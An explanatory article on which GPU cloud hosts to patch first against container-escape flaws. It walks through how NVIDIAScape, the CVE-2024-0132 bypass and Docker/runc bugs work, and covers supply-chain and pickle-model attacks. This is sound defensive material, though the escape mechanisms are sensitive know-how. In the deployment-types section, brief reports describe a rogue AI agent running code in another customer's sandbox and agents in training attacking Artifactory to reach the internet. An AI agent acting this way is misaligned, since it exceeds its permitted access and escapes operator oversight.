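# Which AI infrastructure to patch first when services run user-supplied container images

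## What does it mean for an AI service to run a user's image?

Many companies that sell computing power for AI let users bring their own software. The company provides machines with GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI). The user provides a model, the code around it, and the specific versions of the libraries that code needs. Users usually package these as a container image, which Kubernetes' *Images* defines as "binary data that encapsulates an application and all its software dependencies". The service starts the image as a container, a program that the operating system keeps apart from the other programs on the same machine.

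This suits the user, but it means the service runs programs it did not write, on costly machines that may also hold other customers' data. Occasionally someone finds a flaw that lets code in an image escape its container and take control of the machine underneath. The service then has to patch its machines, often a great many, and it can rarely patch them all at once. The best order depends on what an image touches on its way through the service, so it helps to follow a single job from start to finish.

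### From build file to registry

A small company that has trained a speech transcription model and wants to put it online might rent GPUs from Runpod, a cloud service. In the workflow Runpod documents, the user first writes a handler, a function that receives a request and returns an answer. The user then writes a build file, builds an image from it, pushes the image to a registry and deploys it.

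The build file, or Dockerfile, is a plain text file of instructions. FROM names an existing image to start from. RUN executes whatever command the user writes, and Docker, the company behind the format, sets few limits on that command. ENV sets environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. USER sets the account under which the program will run, and CMD and ENTRYPOINT name the program itself. According to Docker's manual, CMD executes nothing during the build and only records what should run later. The finished image therefore holds files and settings that the user chose. Some of those settings may not be harmless, because software on the service's machines will read them.

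In Runpod's workflow, the user builds the image on their own computer, so the RUN commands execute there with the user's rights and put nobody else at risk. Some services instead build the image from the user's Dockerfile, so the user's commands run on the service's machines before the image is deployed.

Next the image goes to a registry, a store such as Docker Hub from which other machines can download it. Nothing in the image executes there. A service can request the image by tag or by digest. The image's owner can move a tag such as "v1.0.0" to a different image at any time, so a service that inspects an image and later downloads it by tag may get a different one. A digest always points to the same image because it is a hash, a long number computed from the image's contents. Runpod recommends digests for production work, though mainly to make results reproducible.

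### On the host

The service now picks a host, the machine whose kernel will run the container. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It manages memory, files and devices, and enforces rules about which programs may use them. Many services group their hosts into a Kubernetes cluster, a pool of machines that the Kubernetes software manages together. Each host in a cluster is called a node. The host may already be running containers for other tenants, the customers or teams whose work the service has promised to keep separate.

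Every node runs a small agent, the kubelet, which starts and stops containers. Manning's *Running Pods* describes how the kubelet hands this work to a container runtime, the program that turns an image into a running container. The runtime downloads the image and unpacks it. All of this is the service's own code, and it has great power over the machine. On a host that uses Docker, the background program that manages containers runs as root unless the operator has chosen otherwise. Root is the Linux administrator account, which can read and change nearly everything. A root program therefore handles an untrusted user's files before any of the user's code runs, and Docker lists image loading among the ways an attacker might reach that program. Since version 1.3.2, Docker has unpacked images in a separate process confined to one directory, which reduces the risk.

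The node also keeps a copy of the image for reuse. On a shared cluster, this can leak a tenant's private software, because another tenant may be able to start a container from that copy without giving the registry a password. Kubernetes 1.35 checks for this by default, and on older clusters administrators can require a check with the registry every time a container starts.

Then comes the GPU. The driver, the software that operates the chip, sits in the host's kernel, and the image cannot bring its own. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which the service installs on the host, connects the two. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the classic sequence:

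1. A thin wrapper around runC, the low-level program that creates containers, receives the description of the new container.
2. The wrapper adds a hook to that description. A hook is a program that runs at a fixed point in a container's life, in this case after runC has created the container and before the container starts.
3. The hook reads the container's configuration, works out which GPUs the container should get, and passes them in.

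From version 1.18.0 onward, the toolkit by default generates a device specification on demand, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. This specification lists the devices and files that the container needs. Hooks are still involved, since NVIDIA explains that the specification can require command-line tools to prepare the container's file system.

The hook is code that NVIDIA wrote and the service installed. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) note in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that the hook they tested runs with elevated rights on the host. But the hook also reads some input from the user's image. That combination makes this step of the job risky, and it is where *NVIDIAScape*, a flaw that the security company Wiz made public in 2025, occurred.

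The user's program runs only once the container starts. Two Linux kernel features confine it. Namespaces give the program its own view of the machine, so it cannot see processes in other containers or on the host. Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic it can use. The program may well run as root inside the container, but this root is weaker than the host's because Linux divides the administrator's power into separate capabilities, and Docker gives a container only a restricted set of them. An intruder who becomes root inside the container still has to find a way to escape it.

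User namespaces add further protection but are harder to use on GPU machines. They treat root inside the container as an ordinary account outside it, so an attacker who escapes gains much less. Docker supports them but leaves them off by default. On Kubernetes, NVIDIA's GPU Operator installs and updates GPU components across a cluster. Its *Release Notes* for version 26.3.1 list user namespaces as unsupported for containers that request GPUs. The toolkit's hook runs as the ordinary account and cannot read the file it needs, so the container fails to start.

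All these protections rest on one kernel, which every container on the host shares. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from other VMs. Some systems combine the two. Microsoft's Hyper-V containers, for example, each run inside a small VM. In AI clouds, the host is often a VM itself. When Nanos and colleagues broke out of containers at several providers in 2026, they had root on a VM but had not yet reached the physical machine.

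In the last stage, the user's code runs with whatever rights the container gives it. When a customer of the transcription company sends in a recording, the handler passes it to the model, and the text goes back over the network. Runpod also lets users log in to a running container to debug it, so a user can type new commands long after the service accepted the image. An inspection at upload time would miss those commands.

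### Pictures

From here on, "image" always means a container image, although in AI the word usually means a picture. One job can involve both. The developers at blib.la describe a worker for ComfyUI, a program for generating pictures, that runs on Runpod. The worker is packaged as a container image, and requests to it carry pictures, encoded as text, in a field named "images".

Container images and pictures have little in common for security. A container image is a program with settings that the service has agreed to run, while a picture is data that an already installed program opens and reads. A picture can become an attack only if the decoder, the code that converts the file into pixels, has a bug that a specially made file can use to run commands. Even then, the attacker normally starts inside the container, with the rights of the program that opened the picture, and still has to escape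 the container.

### Flaws and fixes

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets people do things they should not be able to do. A patch is a change to the software that removes the mistake. Once a vulnerability in a product is publicly known, it normally gets a CVE, a unique identifier such as CVE-2025-23266. Wiz reported that vulnerability, also called NVIDIAScape, to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, and two days later Wiz publicly explained how the attack worked. Secrecy gave some protection until July, but after that any attacker could read the same explanation as the people responsible for the hosts.

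A patch doesn't protect a service until the provider installs it, which can take a very long time. On one shared Kubernetes cluster that Nanos and colleagues examined in 2026, all the installed software was more than two years out of date. Another provider ran Docker 29.1.3 when fixing a serious flaw required 29.5.1. Neglect surely explains part of this, but patching a GPU host is also expensive, especially when the patch is for the driver.

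NVIDIA's *GPU Driver Upgrades* explains that parts of the driver are modules inside the running kernel. To replace them, an administrator must stop every program that uses the GPU, unload the old modules, load the new ones and restart the programs. The GPU Operator automates this on a cluster. It closes a node to new work, deletes the containers that use its GPUs, restarts the driver, tests it and reopens the node. By default it does not wait for running jobs to finish, so a training run loses any progress it has made since it last saved.

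By default, the GPU Operator also upgrades one node at a time. If we assume ten minutes per node, a cluster of 400 nodes needs 4,000 minutes, or nearly three days. The administrator can raise the number, and the default ceiling of 25% of nodes out of service would allow 100 at once. That would cut the work to about 40 minutes, but a quarter of the GPUs would be unavailable to paying customers at any moment, and jobs on every node would be interrupted. AMD's *Driver Upgrade Guide* describes a similar process of closing nodes and clearing their GPU jobs, and Huawei Cloud tells its customers to keep GPUs in reserve for displaced jobs.

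Patching other layers can take much less work. For NVIDIAScape, an administrator could upgrade to the fixed toolkit without installing a new driver, or disable the vulnerable hook with a line in a configuration file and upgrade later. Administrators can therefore tell a good deal about how much work a fix will take from the name of the vulnerable product.

The software components must also be compatible with one another. Version 26.7.0 of the GPU Operator lists updated versions of thirteen components, including the driver and the toolkit, and one of its new features needs at least Kubernetes 1.34.2 and driver version 580. NVIDIA's *Platform Support* allows upgrades only within a major release or to the next one, so a cluster several major releases behind must be upgraded in steps, each with its own disruption. Updates can also introduce faults. Until 26.7.0, an update that changed only a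 descriptive label could force running jobs off a node. Version 26.3.3 fixed an earlier mistake that exposed network devices to GPU containers and disrupted the traffic between them. Administrators therefore have good reason to try a patch on a few machines first, even though the others remain vulnerable in the meantime.

Most operators run more than one kind of machine. The audit tool that Nanos and colleagues wrote for GPU clouds has to recognise Kubernetes clusters, clusters under Slurm (a job scheduler common in research computing), standalone VMs and bare-metal machines (physical servers used without a VM). These do not all update in the same way. For instance, NVIDIA's GPU Operator manages only the drivers it runs in its own containers, so someone has to manage any driver already on the host separately. The state of one part of a fleet is also a poor guide to the rest. Nanos and colleagues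 got very different security results from two separate environments on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

When a new CVE affects several kinds of machine, the operator has limited working hours to patch them. If patching them all will take three weeks, some hosts will stay open to attack until the third week, and the operator has to choose which ones.

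## How can an image take over the machine that runs it?

An image can take over its host through a container escape, in which code from the image gains control of the host or at least reads data on it. The code can escape through the software that prepares the container, the container runtime and its tools, or the kernel and GPU driver that all containers on the host share. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is part of the preparation software. Researchers have found several serious flaws in it since 2024, and NVIDIA's fixes have gone wrong more than once.

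### NVIDIAScape

In NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266), a program with root privileges on the host picks up a setting from the image and acts on it. The attack requires no memory corruption or careful timing.

That program was a hook called enable-cuda-compat. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, and the hook helps a container built for a newer version of CUDA work with an older driver on the host. Wiz explains that some types of hook run in a clean environment, but "createContainer" hooks like this one inherit the image's environment variables unless a developer prevents it. No developer had done so here, so anyone who could set a variable in an image could also set it for the hook.

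Most variables would have been harmless there, but LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load a library (a file of code for other programs to use) into a program before the program's usual libraries. The library's code then runs with all of that program's rights. The hook started with the container's file system as its working directory, so a short path was enough for it to find a library that the attacker had packed into the image.

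The build file for such an image needs only three lines. Wiz built an image with a small test library and started it with a GPU on a vulnerable host. The library ran a command that reports the current user and wrote the result, root, to a file on the host. The hook runs before the image's own program starts, so restrictions on that program, such as running it as an ordinary user, don't prevent the attack.

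NVIDIAScape is an image-delivered flaw, meaning that starting or running a hostile image triggers it. The attacker must control one environment variable and one file in the image, and someone must start that image with GPU access on a vulnerable host. On a service that accepts users' images, the attacker can start it themselves. Elsewhere, the attacker might trick a developer into running the image or plant it in a registry that the company uses. The host needs no public address, so Wiz calls internet exposure irrelevant when deciding which machines to patch.

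Sources disagree on whether GPU Operator 25.3.1 is vulnerable. NVIDIA's entry in the CVE database, which MITRE (2025) publishes, lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and Operator versions up to 25.3.0 as vulnerable. Wiz also lists Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable. NVIDIA's range is almost certainly right, because Wiz offers its workaround only for Operator versions older than 25.3.1, and The Hacker News (2025) gives 25.3.1 as the fixed version.

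According to NVIDIA's entry, toolkit versions before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only in CDI (Container Device Interface) mode, while versions 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 are vulnerable in every mode. CDI is the format of the device specification that newer toolkits generate. NVIDIA announced the fix, toolkit 1.17.8, in July 2025, but Nanos and colleagues still got the attack to work in 2026.

Operators who cannot upgrade at once have some stopgaps:

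- On a host in the toolkit's older "legacy" mode, an administrator can set disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook to true in the toolkit's configuration file, which turns the hook off.
- On a Kubernetes cluster, an administrator can pass the same flag to the GPU Operator when installing or upgrading it.
- A cluster with an Operator older than 25.3.1 can keep that Operator and have it deploy toolkit 1.17.8. Red Hat systems need a differently labelled build of the toolkit.

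Only the last of these installs the fix. Turning the hook off may break containers that need a newer CUDA than the driver supports, and it may leave some hosts exposed. NVIDIA introduced both the hook and the switch that disables it in version 1.17.5, but older versions in CDI mode are also vulnerable, presumably through other hooks, so hosts running them need the upgrade.

### CVE-2024-0132 and the fix that failed

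The hook behind NVIDIAScape existed because of an earlier flaw in the same compatibility feature. Wiz reported that flaw, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA patched it on 26 September.

At the time, the toolkit supplied the compatibility libraries by mounting them (making a file or directory appear at a second location). It looked for libraries in one directory of the image and mounted each one in the container's standard library directory. Because the container was not yet running, the toolkit did this from the host, before several of the container's restrictions were in force.

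The danger in such work comes from symbolic links, which are files that point to another path. A link inside an image can point out of the container's file system and into the host's. To guard against this, the toolkit first resolved every path to a location inside the container, then mounted the items one after another.

Wiz found that the first mount could change where the second path led. The toolkit expected library files but didn't check that they were files, so an image could give a directory a library's name. With a link in the right place, mounting that directory covered the original folder with one the attacker had chosen. The second path was an ordinary file when the toolkit checked it, but after the first mount it was a link to the top of the host's file system. The toolkit then mounted the host's entire file system inside the container.

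Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, since the program checks one thing and then uses another. To exploit such a flaw, attackers often have to swap a file in the brief interval between the check and the use. Here the toolkit's own first mount made the swap, so the attacker needed only a single well-made image.

The attacker could read the host's files but not change them. That already exposes other customers' data, but a read-only mount also doesn't stop a program from sending messages through a Unix socket, a channel that programs on one machine use to communicate. Wiz used Docker's socket to start a new container with full privileges, which could write to the host. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* quotes Docker's security team as saying that anyone who can reach this interface effectively has root.

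gVisor, a Google system that strengthens isolation by placing an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel, did not fully stop the attack either. Wiz could still mount the host's files inside a gVisor container. The step through Docker's socket needed changes on some Linux distributions. The flaw also worked outside the laboratory, and *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) presents an escape onto a node at the cloud provider DigitalOcean.

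NVIDIA's patch, toolkit 1.16.2, made the toolkit skip directories and symbolic links when mounting libraries. This blocked the attack that Wiz had reported, but Trend Micro found while studying the patch in October 2024 that it did not fully fix the flaw. Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, credits Lei Wang of Huawei with finding a bypass that uses shared volumes and a race condition. A volume is storage outside a container's own file system that several containers can share. In Trend Micro's outline, the attacker runs two hostile images connected by a link in a volume and reaches the host's files if the timing works. The bypass is harder to exploit than the original flaw because the service must let one user run two containers with shared storage.

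NVIDIA gave the bypass its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359, and fixed it in February 2025 with toolkit 1.17.4. This time it removed the risky step, so the toolkit no longer mounted compatibility libraries from the image by default. An administrator can restore the old behaviour with the allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container option, but Trend Micro warns that doing so makes 1.17.4 exploitable. Some users evidently needed the feature, because NVIDIA restored it in 1.17.5 through a new hook, enable-cuda-compat, which Wiz attacked next.

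Because of this history, it is hard to tell from a host's version number alone whether it is vulnerable. A host in legacy mode with default settings was safe from all three flaws on version 1.17.4 but became vulnerable to NVIDIAScape when upgraded to 1.17.5. CDI mode avoided the faulty code in both CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359, and Yupeng recommended it to reduce the risk, but NVIDIAScape affected it in every version up to 1.17.7. Operators therefore need to record each host group's mode and optional settings as well as its version.

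Fixes can also reach Linux distributions late. Tenable's *SUSE SLES15 / openSUSE 15 Security Update* (2026) describes a February 2026 SUSE update covering CVE-2024-0132, about 17 months after NVIDIA's patch.

### The toolkit in 2026

Another check-then-use flaw followed on 1 July 2026. NVIDIA's entry in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) covers all toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 and GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1. The entry gives the type of flaw and its possible effects, including code execution and greater privileges, but not the files or hooks involved. NVIDIA rates the attack as hard to carry out, but it requires few privileges and no action by anyone else.

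This flaw is more troublesome than its brief description might suggest. NVIDIA's entry lists no exception for CDI or any other mode. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* reports no stopgap that meets the company's standards for ease of use and stability, so operators cannot turn off one feature and upgrade later, as they could with NVIDIAScape. They have to install toolkit 1.19.1, which NVIDIA includes in GPU Operator 26.3.2. Amazon released its update for Amazon Linux on 20 July, according to AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026), so customers who rely on Amazon's packages had to wait 19 days.

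More container escape flaws may emerge in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. The huntr page *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit*, where researchers submit flaws for payment, publicly lists several reports from March to May 2026 whose titles claim container escapes, two of them in CDI hooks. The titles alone are weak evidence, and some reports are still pending. But huntr has marked one of the two CDI reports as a duplicate, which means someone else had already reported the same problem.

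The table lists the versions and conditions for the four toolkit flaws. The numbers for CVE-2025-23359 match those in the copy of NVIDIA's bulletin that the UAE Cyber Security Council circulated.

| Flaw | Vulnerable versions | Fixed versions | Configuration needed | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Toolkit up to 1.16.1; Operator up to 24.6.1 | Toolkit 1.16.2; Operator 24.6.2 (both incomplete) | Any mode except CDI | The files in one image |
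| CVE-2025-23359 | Toolkit up to 1.17.3; Operator up to 24.9.1 | Toolkit 1.17.4; Operator 24.9.2 | Any mode except CDI; toolkit 1.17.4 only with the old mounting option on | Two images with a shared volume, plus timing |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | Toolkit up to 1.17.7; Operator up to 25.3.0 | Toolkit 1.17.8; Operator 25.3.1 | CDI mode before toolkit 1.17.5 or Operator 25.3.0; any mode from those versions on | One environment variable and one file in an image |
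| CVE-2026-24260 | Toolkit up to 1.19.0; Operator up to 26.3.1 | Toolkit 1.19.1; Operator 26.3.2 | None stated | Low-privileged access, plus timing |

### Docker and runc

Host software keeps handling a container's files after the container is created. For example, the command docker cp copies files in and out of containers, and Docker's background program does the copying, normally as root. Debian's *CVE-2026-41567* describes a flaw in how Docker unpacked compressed archives sent into a container. Docker carried out its steps in the wrong order, so it looked for the decompression program in the container's file system instead of the host's. A hostile image could contain a fake program with the expected name, and Docker would run it with root's full powers on the host.

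The mistake resembles the one behind NVIDIAScape, but this attack also requires someone to copy a compressed archive into a container made from the hostile image. On a developer's own machine, the attacker has to persuade the developer to do this or hope it happens by chance. An AI service might do it routinely, for instance to load each customer's data into that customer's container, in which case the attacker only has to submit a job. Operators can check whether their services do this by searching their deployment code for the copy command and the API request behind it.

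The fix is in Docker Engine 29.5.1, and one provider in the tests by Nanos and colleagues was still running an earlier release. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists 28.5.2 as vulnerable and 29.5.1 as the fix, so operators on the 28 series probably have to move up a major version. For those who can't upgrade yet, stack.watch's *Docker Moby &lt;29.5.1* lists three workarounds: running only trusted images, blocking the upload request with an authorisation plugin, or no longer sending compressed archives into untrusted containers. A service built around users' images can't adopt the first, but the other two are realistic if its own software can deliver files in another way.

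A companion flaw, CVE-2026-41568, affects the same command. When Docker sets up a container's volumes for a copy, it works out where each one should appear and then creates a file or directory there. Between those two steps, a hostile program in the container could replace part of the path with a link, causing Docker to create the file or directory outside the container. Docker says containers without volumes are not affected. The fixed version uses a feature of the Go programming language that blocks links leading out of a chosen directory, which protects the copy even if the attacker swaps in a link in time.

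runc has had escapes of its own. In CVE-2024-21626, runc versions up to 1.1.11 accidentally left open a handle to a directory on the host. An image could name that handle as its working directory, and its program would then start inside the host's file system. Version 1.1.12 fixed this in January 2024. In November 2025 runc's maintainers announced three more flaws, CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881, with fixes in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. To exploit them, an attacker who can influence a container's mounts swaps a file for a link while runc is setting up the container. The swap redirects a mount or a write to kernel settings that runc was supposed to protect.

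Docker and Kubernetes both commonly rely on runc, so these flaws affect ordinary servers as well as GPU machines. An operator may have far more hosts to patch for a runc flaw than for a toolkit flaw.

### The kernel and the GPU driver

Programs in a container constantly send requests to the host's kernel to open files, reserve memory and send data. If the kernel mishandles one of those requests, a program may be able to take control of the kernel. The separation between containers then disappears, because the kernel enforces it. The attacker only needs to run code in a container, which a debugging session allows, so the image's files and settings can be ordinary.

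Whether an image can exploit a kernel flaw can depend on how the host is configured. CVE-2022-0185, for example, was a memory error in the way Linux handled file-system settings. It first appeared in kernel 5.1 and was fixed in 5.16.2 and in updates to older series. The attack required an administrative capability that Docker withholds from containers by default, but on some hosts a program could obtain that capability by creating its own user namespace.

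Any container with a GPU has to send requests to the GPU driver, which adds to the kernel code the container can reach. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced a use-after-free flaw in the driver, CVE-2026-24187. The driver keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, and an attacker may be able to fill that memory with their own data before the driver uses it again. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to research computing sites, covers this flaw and others announced with it in NVIDIA's AI serving software. It describes the Linux driver flaws as the most relevant to those sites and lists greater privileges and possible code execution among the effects.

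The fixed versions depend on the driver branch. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists drivers below 595.71.05 as vulnerable in the newest branch, but "580.159.03 or lower" and "535.309.01 or less" in the two older ones, which would include those two releases themselves. The different wording may be a translation error, and both releases may well contain the fix, but a cautious operator would install a later one. Some clusters are certainly behind, since GPU Operator 26.3.0 installed driver 580.126.20 by default, which is vulnerable on either reading. GPU Operator 26.7.0 comes with driver 595.91.07.

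NVIDIA classes the flaw as local, meaning that an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. Every customer can do that on a service that accepts users' images, so the classification is no reassurance there. In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a firm that looks after GPU servers for a financial company asked whether it had to patch them, since they had no outside connection. That question is reasonable when a few trusted employees write every program that runs on the servers. Driver fixes are also tempting to postpone because they are the ones that force an operator to stop every GPU job on a host.

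### How many environments had vulnerable versions

Wiz estimated how common the vulnerable toolkit was in each of its two major disclosures. Its 2024 headline for CVE-2024-0132 put the figure at over 35% of cloud environments. Its 2025 estimate for NVIDIAScape was 37%, according to The Hacker News. News reports tended to make stronger claims from these numbers. For example, CRN's *5 Things To Know On ‘Critical’ Nvidia AI Vulnerability* reported that more than 35% of cloud environments "are believed to be vulnerable".

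An environment can contain a vulnerable version without being open to attack. The toolkit comes preinstalled in many machine images and AI platforms, so some copies are on hosts that never start a GPU container. Wiz advises operators to find out where the toolkit is in use and patch those hosts first. CVE-2024-0132 also does not affect hosts that run the toolkit in CDI mode. Turning off the hook that NVIDIAScape exploits protects a host from that attack as a stopgap, but the vulnerable version remains installed, so a scanner that reads only version numbers would still count the host as vulnerable.

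The largest reduction probably comes from the need for a hostile image. If a company runs only images built by its own staff, an outsider would have to compromise its registry or deceive an employee, even if every machine has the vulnerable toolkit. On a GPU cloud with the same version, anyone with an account may be able to submit the image directly. Both companies count equally in Wiz's percentage.

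The 37% figure also counts environments, not hosts or customers. A single neglected test machine might put a large company among the 37%, and that company would count as much as a provider with thousands of shared GPU hosts. The estimates could therefore overstate or understate the number of people at risk. The 2024 and 2025 figures concern different flaws and different ranges of versions, so the difference between them does not show that operators became more careless.

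## Which AI services let outsiders choose the code?

Any customer can choose the code on a service that runs customers' images. Outsiders can also choose it on many build systems. Some services that accept only models or data let outsiders choose it too, because some of those files contain instructions that run when software loads them. On other services, the operator picks every program and outsiders can only send requests. A flaw like NVIDIAScape is far more urgent where outsiders can supply an image, so an operator needs to know who picks the code on each group of hosts.

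### Six types of deployment

Most AI deployments resemble one of the six types in this table.

| Type | Who picks the code | Likeliest way in for a hostile image |
|---|---|---|
| A. Public GPU service that runs customers' images in containers on shared hosts | Any customer | A customer submits it |
| B. The same service with a separate VM for each customer | Any customer | A customer submits it, and it starts inside that customer's VM |
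| C. Internal cluster that staff share, running public images | Employees, and the strangers who publish the images | An employee downloads a poisoned or misleading image |
| D. Build and evaluation runners that execute outsiders' code | Anyone who can submit code | A submitter's build file or program brings it in |
| E. Public model endpoint that runs the operator's own image and accepts only requests | The operator | The operator builds on a poisoned image |
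| F. Single-tenant training machines that run fixed, signed images | The operator | An attacker takes over the build or signing process |

Runpod appears to be a type A service. Its customers can use images from any compatible registry, and Runpod runs Docker for them. In its Community Cloud, the machines belong to individual providers that Runpod vets, so a fix may have to reach hosts that Runpod does not own. Replicate and DigitalOcean's Paperspace have also run GPU containers from images that customers controlled. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes attacks on more than ten cloud providers that used a single toolkit flaw and required only control of the image.

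Customers choose their code just as freely on type B, but if they escape the container, they are still inside a VM. Google's Cloud Run is close to this type. Google Cloud's *Cloud Run for multi-tenant platforms running untrusted code* states that container instances are strictly isolated from each other, even when they belong to the same service.

Companies seldom publish details of their internal clusters, but a typical type C cluster might run Kubernetes and let researchers start jobs from images on Docker Hub. The researchers are trustworthy, but they may know nothing about who made the images. In 2024 Wiz warned that allowing third-party images or AI models raises the risk "either internally or as-a-service", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia Container Toolkit found to have worrying security flaws*.

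Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, operates a type D system as part of Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. Users supply a Dockerfile, and Hugging Face builds the image. Wiz tested this in 2024, first with a hostile command in the CMD instruction, and found the running container well isolated. Wiz then moved the command to a RUN instruction, which executes during the build. There the command ran in a different environment, connected to an internal registry that also held other customers' images. Wiz could download and overwrite those images, so an attacker could have used the build system to plant hostile images in other people's applications.

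People who aren't the operator's customers may also be able to submit code to a runner. Modal is a cloud service where customers run code in sandboxes (isolated environments for untrusted programs). In July 2026, a rogue AI agent used one customer's endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in that customer's sandboxes without logging in. Modal's chief technology officer said that the platform's isolation held (quoted in Willison, 2026).

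On runners that train or test AI agents, the code may come from the agent itself, so the operator doesn't choose it even if no outsider submits a program. Nanos and colleagues describe how agents that OpenAI was training in 2026 attacked Artifactory, which they used to install packages, and reached the internet through it.

A type E operator typically packages a model server, such as vLLM or NVIDIA's Triton, in its own image and lets customers send it text, pictures or recordings. But the operator may be renting space on shared hosts. Nanos and colleagues found that one shared Kubernetes cluster hosted a prominent company that sells access to open models. The company's customers could only send requests, but other tenants of the cluster could run whatever they liked. For patching purposes, those hosts were type A, even though the company's own product was type E, so operators should classify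 their hosts by everything that runs on them.

Type F is common among the largest AI developers. According to Nanos and colleagues, these developers rent whole bare-metal clusters and give the cloud provider very limited access. A signature on an image lets a machine verify who approved the image and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures keep out unapproved images only if the machine blocks every image that lacks a valid one.

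### How a hostile image arrives

On types A and B, an attacker can simply become a customer, and can submit a new image whenever the last one fails.

Operators who never accept images from strangers can still receive hostile code through a compromised registry. In March 2026 attackers broke into the build system of Aqua Security, which publishes Trivy, a program that scans images for known vulnerabilities. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how they used stolen credentials to upload hostile versions of Trivy to Aqua's official page on Docker Hub. The uploads looked exactly like Aqua's own. People who downloaded certain version tags, or "latest", between 19 and 23 March may have received malware that steals passwords and keys. After Aqua first tried to clean up, the attackers pointed "latest" at a hostile image again.

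Some of those images could take over the host without exploiting a container escape flaw. Several common ways of running Trivy give it access to Docker's socket, which amounts to root on the machine. Docker tells anyone who ran a malicious version this way to treat the whole host as compromised.

Five weeks after the Trivy attack began, attackers compromised KICS, a configuration-file scanner from the security company Checkmarx, in much the same way. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) says the company began a review within about half an hour and found that the new images had no matching release in the official source code. Docker calls such attacks "the new baseline". It has an interest in saying this because it sells hardened images as a remedy, but two successful attacks on security tools five weeks apart make the claim believable.

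Requesting images by digest would have protected operators who had already recorded the digest of a clean version, but not those who had recorded the digest of a hostile one. Docker therefore also recommends checking signed provenance, a record of who built an image and from what source code. This check is limited on type F machines, because an attacker who controls the build system may be able to get a hostile image signed.

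Attackers can also trick developers into choosing a malicious image. Morag (2025), in *Cryptomining Supply-Chain Abuse on Docker Hub*, describes ten hostile images, some with names such as "ai-train" and "tensor-train-vis", with 31,462 downloads in total. An older group of 64 images posed as common software such as Python and MySQL and had almost 6.5 million downloads. Scripts probably made many of these downloads, so the totals don't show how many people were deceived. Both groups mined cryptocurrency as soon as a container started, and the AI-themed group earned its owners only about $5,200 to $6,300 over roughly four months. But an attacker could distribute an image containing a container-escape exploit in the same way.

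Model repositories have the same problem. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that included a script to install password-stealing software on Windows. The copy had over 200,000 downloads, although HiddenLayer suspected someone had inflated the number. The attack targeted developers' computers, which often hold the credentials for a company's registry or cluster.

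### Wiz's advice on what to patch first

For NVIDIAScape, Wiz advises operators to start with hosts that are likely to run containers built from untrusted or public images, and to disregard internet exposure. A host usually fetches an image over an outgoing connection to a registry, so a firewall that blocks every incoming connection still lets the image through. Many security teams patch public-facing machines first, but a training machine with no public address can be in more danger than a public web server that runs only its operator's image.

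The advice puts types A to D ahead of types E and F, but it is less helpful for choosing among the first four. A public GPU service and an internal cluster both run "untrusted or public" images, even though a stranger can submit one directly only to the GPU service. The advice also covers only how likely an attack is, so an operator still has to consider what an attacker would gain from each host.

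Internet exposure can matter in one other case, when a machine's Docker interface is open to the internet. Morag found attackers using a hostile image against such machines. Anyone who can reach the interface can start any image, even on a machine that should run only a fixed set. Control of Docker already gives the attacker root, so upgrading the toolkit would not make the machine safe. The operator has to close the interface first.

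### Services that accept only models

Some services supply the image themselves and ask the customer only for a model. These services may not be type E, even though a model is mostly numbers, because many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file can run code.

*PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes the contents of such a file as a "pickle program", a sequence of simple instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions put values into memory. One looks up a Python function by name, and another calls that function with values from the file. An ordinary model file uses these instructions to recreate the arrays that hold the model's numbers. A hostile file can instead name a function that executes operating system commands, which then run while the model is loading.

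In 2024, Wiz researchers ran their own code on Hugging Face by uploading a model. They changed a copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, so that loading it would open a remote command line. They uploaded it as a private model and ran it through the Inference API, a Hugging Face service that runs models for visitors, and the command line opened. A second version answered ordinary questions normally but treated anything after a secret keyword as a command. Hugging Face already scanned pickle files and labelled dangerous ones, but it still ran them because much of the community depended on the format.

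Wiz researchers ran their own code in a container on Hugging Face's Kubernetes cluster without supplying a container image. A common misconfiguration then let them take on the node's identity and read the service's secrets. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the problems.

Safer formats are now widespread. The best known is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed. A safetensors file has a header of at most 100 MB that describes the model's arrays, followed by the raw numbers, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* calls it the default format on the company's site. The PyTorch Foundation, which oversees several major open-source AI projects, accepted it as a project in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

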